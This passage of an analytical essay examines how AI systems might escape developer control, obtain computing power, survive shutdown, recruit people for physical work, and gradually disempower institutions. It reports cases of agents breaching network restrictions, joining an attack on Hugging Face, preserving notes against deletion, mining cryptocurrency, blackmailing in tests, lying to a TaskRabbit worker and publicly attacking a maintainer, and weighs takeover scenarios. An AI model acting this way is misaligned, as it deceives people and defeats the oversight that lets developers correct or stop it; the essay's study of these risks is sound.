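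The next escape came on September 20. An agent was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, when it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, and the monitors did flag this one within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August procedures gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

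OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with its training environments offline.

The pause is good evidence that a developer can still stop its strongest models when it decides to, but it was an easy case because one company owned the machines, knew which model was involved, and could bear the delay. The failed shutdown is less reassuring, because a stop command sent through software can fail for the same ordinary reasons as any other software. Having a person cut the power is a better backup, provided that someone has planned for it and can get there quickly.

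### Computing power and money

A frontier model needs servers with specialised chips. To run outside its developer's data centres, it would have to use someone else's servers, either by taking computing power without permission or by earning money to rent it.

Agents have taken over computing resources on a small scale. An experimental agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency on the chips its developers were using to train it, and opened a hidden connection to an outside server, according to AI Productivity's *AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox, Opened SSH Tunnels, and Mined Crypto*. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a sandbox that another organisation was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Neither ROME nor OpenAI's agents came close to supporting themselves. ROME's developers could take back their chips whenever they noticed. The rented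 sandbox could run scripts and pass on web requests, which takes far less computing power than running a frontier model.

Renting servers openly requires an account, a means of payment and often proof of identity. The July agents had trouble even creating accounts. Hugging Face turned some of them away as bots, and OpenAI has seen no sign that any of them created an account there. A person could have created one in minutes, and in Holden Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent the servers.

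Earning money might be easier for an AI system than spending it. A system that can do office work remotely only needs to sell that work for more than its servers cost, and its customers might never find out that an AI was doing it. If it succeeded, it could rent more servers and run more copies, until the extra copies drove down the price of their work. But banks and payment companies can freeze accounts. Cryptocurrency would avoid some of that, though the company that owns the servers could still turn them off. Neither ROME nor the July agents covered their own costs, so the case for this step still rests mostly on what models can do in ordinary jobs.

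### Running copies elsewhere and surviving removal

An AI agent consists of a model and a much smaller program that connects the model to its tools. The model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, fill a very large file. The small program can run almost anywhere, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, the program becomes useless as soon as the developer cuts the connection. The agent can keep working after that only if it has a copy of the weights on machines that the developer doesn't control.

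To copy itself elsewhere, an AI system would have to reach its weights, move them out without being stopped, and find servers that could run them. The July agents gained deep access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so reaching the weights may be easier than it sounds. The motives that Wijk and colleagues list for joining the attack include the grader's code, solutions to tasks and shared infrastructure, but not copying the model elsewhere. Researchers have demonstrated self-spreading AI programs on closed test networks, where nobody was trying to guard a frontier model or find its copies.

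Some companies publish the weights of capable models, so an escaped AI system could run one without stealing it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But the escaped system would be starting a different system, with whatever tendencies that model's developer had trained into it, and the two might not work together.

To survive removal, an AI system also needs spare copies in places that defenders have not found, and a way to detect and replace lost ones. So far, agents have mostly preserved information. Some OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages, including posts about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the wiki's administrator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup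 page whose name began with "ZZZ". In July, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of other agents. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its system of signatures.

On July 6, OpenAI erased every message on the earlier board, but agents had a new one running two days later. OpenAI says it had trained the research model while an unintended board was available. Deleting the messages did not remove the model's tendency to look for such channels. The notes could have an effect only if another agent read them, and OpenAI was launching all the agents. If it had stopped, the project would have ended even if the notes had survived.

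### Cutting the power

People can try to stop an AI system by cutting the power to a data centre, seizing its servers or disconnecting it from the network. The system might interfere with the building's power or locks, but that would require control over physical equipment. These measures work best when one company owns all the machines running copies of the system. Once the copies have spread across many owners and countries, somebody has to find each machine and persuade its owner or a court to act before the system moves elsewhere.

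People would also have to know what they were fighting. In a RAND Corporation exercise, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes working out who or what was responsible as a key need, because the international response depended on it. The July case was far simpler, since it involved a single developer, OpenAI, which had records of its agents' actions and was willing to share them. OpenAI still took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to link its agents to the attack.

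If nobody could find every copy of an AI system, a government might consider acting against all computers at once. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examined three ways to attempt this, considering only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. None was reliable, according to a summary of the paper, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

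The most violent option for stopping a rogue AI system is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids across a wide area. The pulse would hit hospitals and water systems as well as the system's servers, and another nuclear power might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. It also might not work, since some servers might be shielded or have their own generators. If a few copies of the system survived, the people hunting them would have lost much of the equipment they needed.

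Shutting down the internet would do less direct damage, but the internet has no central switch. Its many separately owned networks can send traffic around a break. RAND found a complete shutdown nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences. A shutdown also would not stop a server that still had power. Copies of the AI system would lose contact with each other and with most of their targets, which could help the defenders, but the copies could carry on when the connection returned. The defenders would also have to coordinate a worldwide search for them without the internet.

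The last option is to send specialised AI programs after the rogue system. This would leave the power grid intact, and something like it already has support inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that "We will need powerful, aligned AI for defense", including protection against rogue agents in real time. But a program that can hunt a capable system across the world's computers would need wide access and little supervision, so its makers might lose control of it as well. This is a particular worry because, in July, most of the agents that came across others breaking the rules joined in.

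Vermeer's study covers last resorts and leaves out more localised measures, so its results don't show that people would be helpless. Cooperating governments could close data centres one at a time, starting with the largest. This would be slower than hitting everything at once and would depend on trust between countries, but it would spare most of the world's hospitals and banks.

### Could a large population protect itself?

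Karnofsky argues that a large AI population could secure itself against shutdown. But the several hundred million copies in his scenario would run on the computers that had trained them, and nearly all of those would be in large data centres, which the authorities could find. If the authorities closed them, only the copies running elsewhere would remain.

The remainder could still be large. If the copies had secretly obtained a thousandth of that computing power, several hundred thousand of them could work for a year, hundreds of times the number that used OpenAI's message board. A group of that size could do serious harm, and if its servers were scattered among those of ordinary customers, people might never be sure they had found them all. So Karnofsky is probably right that a population that had already got its weights out and could pay for servers would be very hard to eradicate.

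His assumption that the copies would work together looks more plausible after July. Agents with different tasks joined common projects, and the investigators saw no sign that they tried to free-ride on each other's work. But one OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, so other models might do so less readily. The agents' teamwork was also uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied.

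AI systems that survived in hiding would still be far from having control. They would have to keep their electricity use and network traffic modest, and anything they did on a large scale would help investigators find them. Their weights would also become outdated. The developer could train better models and run far more copies of them to search for the hidden systems, although this would help only if the new models were trustworthy.

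To hold large data centres openly, AI systems would need somebody to guard the doors and keep the cooling running. For now, that would have to be people. They might protect the systems because they owned the servers and made money from them, or because their government had come to rely on the systems. The authorities would then have to overcome those people before they could switch the systems off.

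## Getting people to do the physical work

An AI system that needs a server carried into a building could get a person to do it instead of a robot. People run errands for strangers every day, usually without asking why. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents that hire people, argues that an agent gains all the physical abilities of anyone it hires, including driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. But the agent has these abilities only while the person is willing to help, and they are limited by the person's competence.

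### Pay, deception, threats and alliance

A system could pay people, deceive them, threaten them or win them over.

| Way of getting help | What the system must supply | What the person must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Money, a clear task and a way to check the result | The task and the price | Nobody takes the job, the worker does it badly, or a bank freezes the account |
| Deception | A believable identity and a reason for the task | A false story that fits what they can see | The person makes a mistake because they don't know the real aim, or checks the story with somebody else |
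| Threats | Something the person fears, and a reason to believe the threat | What will happen if they refuse | The person refuses, goes to the police or does the job badly on purpose |
| Willing alliance | A promise, a cause or a relationship that the person values | That they are helping an AI system, and roughly what it wants | The ally changes their mind, talks, or starts to pursue their own aims |

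An AI system that pays people to do physical work doesn't have to persuade them of much. Someone paid $20 to photograph a shopfront does not need to know who wants the picture, or that the customer is software. But a worker hired this way has no reason to take risks for the system, keep its secrets or keep working when the money stops. The system also has to judge the work from whatever evidence the worker sends, and a photograph of a new lock doesn't show whether the lock works.

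An AI system could use deception to get help from people who would refuse if they knew the purpose. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of an email about a secret payment. He then joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's finance chief and other colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes, and transferred about $25 million. Human criminals ran the fraud, but nothing they did on the call required a body. The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Most physical projects take longer than a bank transfer, so the people working on them have more time to check.

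There is evidence that AI systems will make threats, but hardly any that their threats work. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests set in a fictional company, where a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Because the executive was fictional, the tests could not show whether a real person would have given in. A real case came in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent published an article attacking his character. Shambaugh did not accept the code, and he wrote publicly about the incident. A system with something more damaging to reveal might have had more success, but each threat also alerts another person to a possible scheme.

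An ally who knows what the AI system is doing is more useful to it than an unwitting worker, because the ally can deal with unexpected problems, lie to an inspector and recruit others. But the ally is also more dangerous to the system, because they know what to report.

### An AI headquarters

Holden Karnofsky's scenario on Cold Takes depends heavily on human allies. People could shut down the large data centres, so the AI systems need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, and build robots and military equipment. They might win allies by manipulating people, threatening them, or honestly promising that the AI systems will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better.

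The systems give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies rent servers and acquire property in their own names. The systems could also get help by threatening political leaders or the heads of AI companies, and a government might even agree to protect the headquarters. The headquarters expands as it earns money. By the time outsiders understand that the systems there are seeking autonomy, it might have enough allies and weapons that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

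Karnofsky also considers a world in which people have deliberately kept advanced AI scarce. An escaped system would then have little competition for servers, and it might need only a few human allies at first. These allies could look to outsiders like people renting computers to trade on financial markets. He calls all this speculative and offers it as an example of how AI systems might avoid shutdown.

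Critics think that scenarios of this kind skip the hardest steps. They doubt that a system on a screen could inspire the loyalty that conquerors won in person. It could use a human front man, but the followers would be loyal to him, so the system would depend on him. If the system held territory, governments could blockade it. They also doubt that people hired online could build advanced weapons or factories within months, however intelligent the system directing them. Such projects need special equipment, raw materials, experiments and practice. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, with a government paying for it.

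One reply is that people without any official title have often ruled by influencing the official ruler. Some of them lost power when the ruler stopped listening, which is the kind of dependence the critics mean. Another reply is that AI models learn from vast amounts of human writing and conversation, so they might well become skilled at persuasion without anyone training them for it. This answers the doubt about where the skill would come from, but a persuasive system would still need its supporters to turn up for work.

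The early part of Karnofsky's scenario has a close human precedent. From 2020 to 2023, Christina Chapman kept computers in her Arizona home for North Korean workers posing as Americans to get remote jobs. The workers could not enter the country and could act there only through a screen, so they paid her to receive the laptops that employers sent and keep them running. Investigators found more than 90 of them. The scheme reached over 300 companies and brought in more than $17 million before the authorities stopped it, and a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

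Unlike laptops in a house, a factory that builds military equipment needs suppliers, deliveries, building permits and specialists who would recognise what they were making. Karnofsky might answer that the headquarters could begin as an ordinary business and change its purpose later. That would hide the early stages, but the staff would have to accept the change or fail to notice it.

### Paid errands

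The idea of an AI system hiring a person became famous in March 2023, when OpenAI described a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then provided the CAPTCHA answer.

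A researcher had suggested that GPT-4 use TaskRabbit, and operated the site for it because the model could not browse the web. People often leave this out and say the model thought of hiring someone and did so itself. The model did come up with the lie. The testers concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at gaining resources and copying itself without help. The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model could lie convincingly to a suspicious stranger in one short exchange, but it isn't evidence about physical work, since the worker only solved a puzzle on a screen.

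Agents can now do much of what the researcher did. On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, an agent can search for people, post a task, check the proof and release the payment. Its example tasks include inspecting a shop, collecting a package and recording an event. Sign-ups passed half a million within three weeks of the launch, but growth later slowed. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and the home page listed more than 787,000 profiles in December, an increase of about 11,000 in five months. A profile is only an offer to work, and the page did not show how many jobs had been completed.

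The best available count of completed jobs comes from RentAHuman itself. Co-founder Patricia Tani confirmed more than 5,500 by March, less than six weeks after the launch (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). That is about 145 a day, or the work of about 18 full-time employees if each job took an hour.

Outsiders have not confirmed even that. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Customers had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those had no worker assigned, because a customer can close a task without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a small job, did the work and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid.

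Others had similar trouble. Soon after the launch, Gizmodo could find only one person who said he had completed a task and been paid, and that task was checking access keys in computer files. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days that a WIRED reporter, Reece Rogers, spent on the site. He cut his rate to $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, so he began applying for jobs. One agent offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off.

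Most of the site's listings seem to come from people, although its name suggests that the customers are AI agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks collected on 31 May. The site labelled the customer as human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72, and those 72 appeared under only 20 names. More than half of the 779 tasks (404) had already been cancelled. Physical action was part of 75% of the tasks from customers labelled as agents or bots, compared with 45% of those from customers labelled as human. This is what one would expect if agents hire people mainly for physical work, but YeckehZaare treats that explanation as a hypothesis because nobody has verified the labels.

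Mehta and Deshkumar looked at how customers had posted each task. Of the 303 tasks they studied, 99 had come through software channels rather than the website. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, though a person could have written the program and chosen the tasks. The site labelled nearly all customers as human, including all who used these channels, so workers could not tell whether a machine was hiring them. A post from one of the automated accounts, which offered $90 for a robot shell design and included the explanation "I need a body", received 31 applications.

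JURIST notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for the company or developer that connected it. That company or developer can also disconnect it. Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, lists uses such as photographing shop interiors, running an AI-managed laundromat and recording household chores to train robots. The people who record chores are helping to close the robotics gap.

### Shops with an AI manager

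Andon Labs, an AI safety company, uses AI agents to manage a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where people do the physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. At the shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports that Luna did not always say at the start of an interview that it was an AI, but admitted it when asked.

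Recruitment was therefore not much of an obstacle. People took jobs under an AI manager and usually turned up. Luna was less reliable at managing them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna acted, because it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. People at Andon Labs then reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna also falsely claimed to have signed the shop's lease, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's country menu, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

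The café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread in time. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and the café had taken $5,700 in sales. Andon Labs blamed the ordering mistakes on the limited amount of text the model could keep in view, which made it lose track of older orders. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that six months later the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

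Future AI systems may avoid some of these mistakes. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and better record-keeping would fix much of the forgetting. A human manager might not have made a profit in the same café either. The greater limitation is that Andon Labs supplied nearly everything needed to employ people. It provided the money and is the legal employer of the shop's staff, whose pay is guaranteed. An AI system hiding from the authorities would have to get all of that through a front company or an ally, and pay the wages out of its own earnings.

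### People who act for a chatbot

Some people have helped AI systems without pay because they believed the systems wanted something. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said it asked him for a lawyer, so he invited one to his house to talk to it. Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality, cut off his account and with it his access to LaMDA, and later dismissed him.

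In 2025, CNN reported a case closer to Karnofsky's scenario. A man in New York State, whom it called James, came to believe that he had to free a "digital god" inside ChatGPT. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system for his basement and followed the chatbot's instructions for setting it up. He told his wife he was building something like an Alexa, a cover story ChatGPT had suggested. He could not have moved ChatGPT onto the computer, because he never had the model's weights. His delusion ended when he read a newspaper article about another man with a very similar one.

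Encouragement can also be dangerous when the aim is the person's own. Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, and it responded approvingly to his plan to kill the Queen. On Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Police arrested him before he reached her, and a court later sentenced him to nine years. Chail was mentally ill and already had a grievance, so the case shows that a chatbot can strengthen a person's intention, but not that it can choose a goal and find someone to carry it out.

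People can support an AI system without being deluded. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media, after an exchange about what it would do with the money. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users wanted to keep a product they liked, and there is no sign that GPT-4o organised them, but their objections kept a model in service that its developer had meant to retire.

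Nobody knows how common such devotion is. The reported cases come from hundreds of millions of users, and journalists hear mostly about the extreme ones. Even a very small share of those users would be enough for a system that needed a few helpers. But the system would have to find them, and the people most easily persuaded may not be reliable. James could follow instructions and keep a secret from his family for a while. Running a server room for years would also take steadiness and good judgement, which delusional people often lose.

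### Can instructions replace skill?

An AI system that relied on people for physical work would need helpers who were capable as well as loyal. If it could talk a beginner through skilled work, it could recruit almost anyone. Otherwise, it would have to find already skilled people, who are scarcer and more likely to recognise what the work is for.

In August 2025 Anthropic tested this in a one-day experiment called Project Fetch. It randomly split eight employees with no robotics experience into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first by steering it and then by writing a program. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the Claude team took about half the time. Its advantage was largest in connecting to the robot and its sensors. With only two teams, one good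 programmer could have made much of the difference. The work was also mostly coding, which models do well, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a novice can learn manual skills from instructions.

In a larger trial of manual skill, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices in the summer of 2025 to work in a biology laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, which is four or five people in each group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers later estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no benefit.

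Novices gain far more from AI on written problems than in the laboratory. Scale AI and SecureBio gave beginners difficult written problems in biology, and those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. In mid-2025, however, good answers did not lead to good laboratory work. The models in both studies are now well out of date. Better ones would probably give clearer advice, and one that could watch through a camera might catch mistakes that a beginner would never think to mention.

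Instructions have worked much better in a narrower job. In a study published in 2021, eight nurses who had never performed a heart ultrasound used software that analyzed the image and gave them directions for moving the probe. They scanned 240 patients, and experts judged the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of cases. The nurses already knew how to handle patients, the machine was ready for use, and they got a correction within seconds of each wrong movement. A beginner in a laboratory may learn that something went wrong only days later, without knowing which step caused it.

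During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, many just out of high school, watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium, without knowing what the machines were for. When they produced more than the physicists who had developed the equipment, the two groups held a contest, and the women won. According to Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge, the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials, while the women followed their training. Instructions could replace skill for the operators because physicists had designed the machines and engineers were there to repair them.

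An AI system could get people to do part of a job by breaking it into simple steps. Building and repairing the equipment would still require skilled workers, so the system could try to hire experts. The Debrief reports that a few scientists have offered specialist skills on RentAHuman.

### From errands to a workforce

An errand takes one person an hour. If that person refuses or does it badly, the AI system can ask someone else, and most workers will never think about the errand again. AI agents can already get errands done this way if they have money and a person has given them an account. A few errands, such as renting a room or moving a computer, might be enough for some purposes.

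A secret project needs the same people for months or years, and each of them could expose it. If each participant had a 1% chance per year of giving the project away by talking, quitting or making a mistake, a project with 10 participants would have a 90% chance of lasting a year undiscovered. With 100 the chance would be 37%, and with 1,000 it would be practically zero. Real risks are not independent, and a worker who knows only one small step can't reveal much. But workers kept ignorant can't correct errors they don't understand, so the system would have to catch those errors itself.

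The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were building. An army, a wartime censor and closed towns protected the project, but Soviet spies still got in. An AI system in hiding would have none of those protections, so the Manhattan Project is weak evidence that it could keep such a large project secret.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better comparison for a group without a state behind it. It had thousands of devoted followers, including trained scientists, and it had its own buildings and a great deal of money. It worked on weapons for years without the police stopping it, and in 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway. Yet many of its projects failed. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, attributed these failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. A more capable adviser might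 have prevented some of them. The case suggests that loyal followers can do serious harm in secret, but Aum never came close to controlling Japan, and the police broke up its leadership within months of the attack.

Running a country's power stations, factories and transport would take millions of people, and no AI system could hide that. Paying even a million workers $3,000 each would cost $3 billion a month, and the money would pass through banks and tax offices that could stop it. The workers would also need food, housing and fuel from other people who had agreed to cooperate. AI direction might make each worker more productive, but RentAHuman's few thousand jobs and Andon Labs' handful of employees are no evidence that an AI system could recruit on this scale. Governments and large companies already have workforces of this size, along with the payrolls and legal authority to direct them,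 so an AI system would not need to recruit anyone if those organisations had come to follow its decisions.

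## When AI decides and people still do the physical work

A factory's staff may notice little when its managers start letting an AI system decide what to make, whom to hire and which suppliers to use. The same people still load the lorries, and nobody has attacked or recruited anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that enough of these handovers could add up to a lasting loss of control, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

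### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments serve people partly because people force them to, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on another reason, that institutions cannot run without people. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so most companies have to hire people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator will lose tax revenue if he treats the population badly enough, and soldiers may refuse to protect him.

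This pressure weakens as AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to what happens in states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. It still taxes its citizens heavily, though, so it is an imperfect test of what happens when a state stops needing its citizens.

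Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI systems. A company that has a person check every purchase may lose business to one that lets an AI system buy immediately, and governments may fear falling behind their rivals in the same way. This change could begin while people still hold all the jobs. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use language models, predicts that people working with AI assistants will outcompete people working alone before AI agents replace both groups. If what these teams produce no longer reflects people's own values, important work will start to move away from those values.

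Fixing one institution can also put more strain on another. Suppose wages collapse and the government supports everyone with taxes on AI profits. People would then rely on a government that no longer needs their work, and the companies that pay the taxes would have money to lobby it.

In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have less and less influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way of restoring it, so depending on AI is not enough. If institutions still need people for physical work, those people may have a way to restore their influence.

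### If AI automates only office work

Kulveit and colleagues do not separately consider a world where AI does the office work and people do the rest. Their argument would apply unevenly there:

| What institutions need from people | If AI does only office work | If robots are capable too |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | They still need builders, drivers, nurses and repair crews | They need few people or none |
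| Planning and administration | They need few people beyond those the law requires | The same |
| Taxes | They lose income tax from office staff but keep it from manual workers | They live mostly on AI profits |
| Force | They still need soldiers and police, though AI does much of the watching and planning | They could use machines |

Of the people still doing physical work, soldiers and police may matter most, because they can refuse to use force. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automating the security forces would remove revolution as a last resort. Without robots, AI could read messages and predict protests, but people would still have to make the arrests. In February 1986, Philippine troops refused to attack the crowds protecting a group of rebel officers, and President Marcos fled within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but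 the army replaced him and cleared the streets. Refusal works when it spreads faster than a government can replace the people who refuse, and a government with AI surveillance could find the first people to refuse sooner.

Workers could lose their economic power before robots can do all the physical work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks until none are left. In this model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The usual explanation is that workers are scarce while most production still needs them, but as tasks run out, more people compete for each one that remains.

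The model assumes that automation finishes within a fixed time. If automation stalled after office work, wages for physical work could stay high until robots improved. But millions of former office workers would be looking for that work. They could learn to stack shelves in days, so shelf-stackers would have little bargaining power. Electricians would keep theirs for longer because training one takes years.

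### When hard-to-replace workers have won

British coal miners won strikes in 1972 and 1974 and lost one in 1985, although they did much the same job each time. In 1972 their strike caused power cuts, and the government gave them a large pay rise. Two years later, with industry on a three-day week to save electricity, the prime minister called an election over a second dispute and lost office. By the time the miners struck again in 1984, a new government had stockpiled coal at power stations. During the strike, power stations burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers returned to work after a year, without an agreement.

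Skill did not protect American air traffic controllers from dismissal either. About 13,000 went on strike illegally in August 1981, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept a reduced number of flights going. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the government was willing to accept that. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts did much better in October 2024, when they won a 62% pay rise over six years after a three-day strike. They later won protections against automation as well.

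In these cases, the outcome depended on how hard the workers were to replace and whether the employer could hold out longer than they could. An AI-run company might prepare well for a strike, with large stocks and alternative suppliers, while its workers would still need to buy food every week. The limits of robots may therefore not be enough to preserve workers' bargaining power.

Strikes are also mostly about pay. Workers could win every pay dispute and still have no say over what AI decides, which would be the milder kind of disempowerment. The German general strike of March 1920 is a better test of whether workers can take back political control. After Wolfgang Kapp and his allies seized Berlin by force, workers shut down much of the city's transport, water and power. Officials refused orders, the central bank would not give Kapp money, and he gave up after four days.

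The 1920 general strike against Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Germany shows how little a ruler can do without people's cooperation, even with soldiers in the capital. But everyone knew when Kapp had seized power, and the elected government was still there to oppose him. If governments hand over decisions to AI gradually, there may be no obvious day to stop work, and the elected government will be the one giving the orders.

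### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra describes an extreme case in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces do the physical work. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough to sustain a population of AI systems this way. Lee's estimate was much higher because so many jobs require somebody to be in a particular place, such as at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole, or in a crawl space to connect a cable. As Cotra and Lee describe these jobs, robots might do 99% of the work at a site and still need a person for the rest.

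A small crew could shut down a mine that many factories depend on, but crews scattered across different continents would need a way to plan together. If AI systems ran the phone networks, payments and news, the workers might not learn that others were ready to stop work.

Lee doubts that people would put up with such a society, but some already put up with parts of it. Burger King announced this year that it was putting an AI chatbot called Patty in staff headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Patty tracks whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you, and alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low. Warehouse workers have followed spoken instructions from software for decades about which shelf to go to and how many items to pick. They do this for a wage, though, and can quit for a job with a human boss.

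*Algorithmic management*, the use of software to do part of a manager's job, is common. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Ordinary scheduling programs count, so these figures are a poor measure of how much AI decides. A European Parliament study, EPRS (2025), finds that most current tools help human managers rather than replace them, but often make work more intense.

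Workers have some power to keep these tools out. In Japan and the four European countries, managers at firms without them cited staff resistance more often than any other reason except cost. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed British call centres in telecoms and finance, where 81.3% of respondents had their voices recorded constantly. Union representatives said AI scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers distrusted scores they could not explain, but felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and workers could challenge a score. This supports Lee's doubt, since a society run entirely by AI would have no human manager to appeal to.

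Workers also know things that an AI manager doesn't. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes how Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". If the staff had done exactly what Mona said, the café would soon have come to a halt. Unions also use this tactic against human managers, and call it working to rule. It would become less effective as AI systems learned more about the workplace, which they would do quickly with footage from cameras worn on workers' heads.

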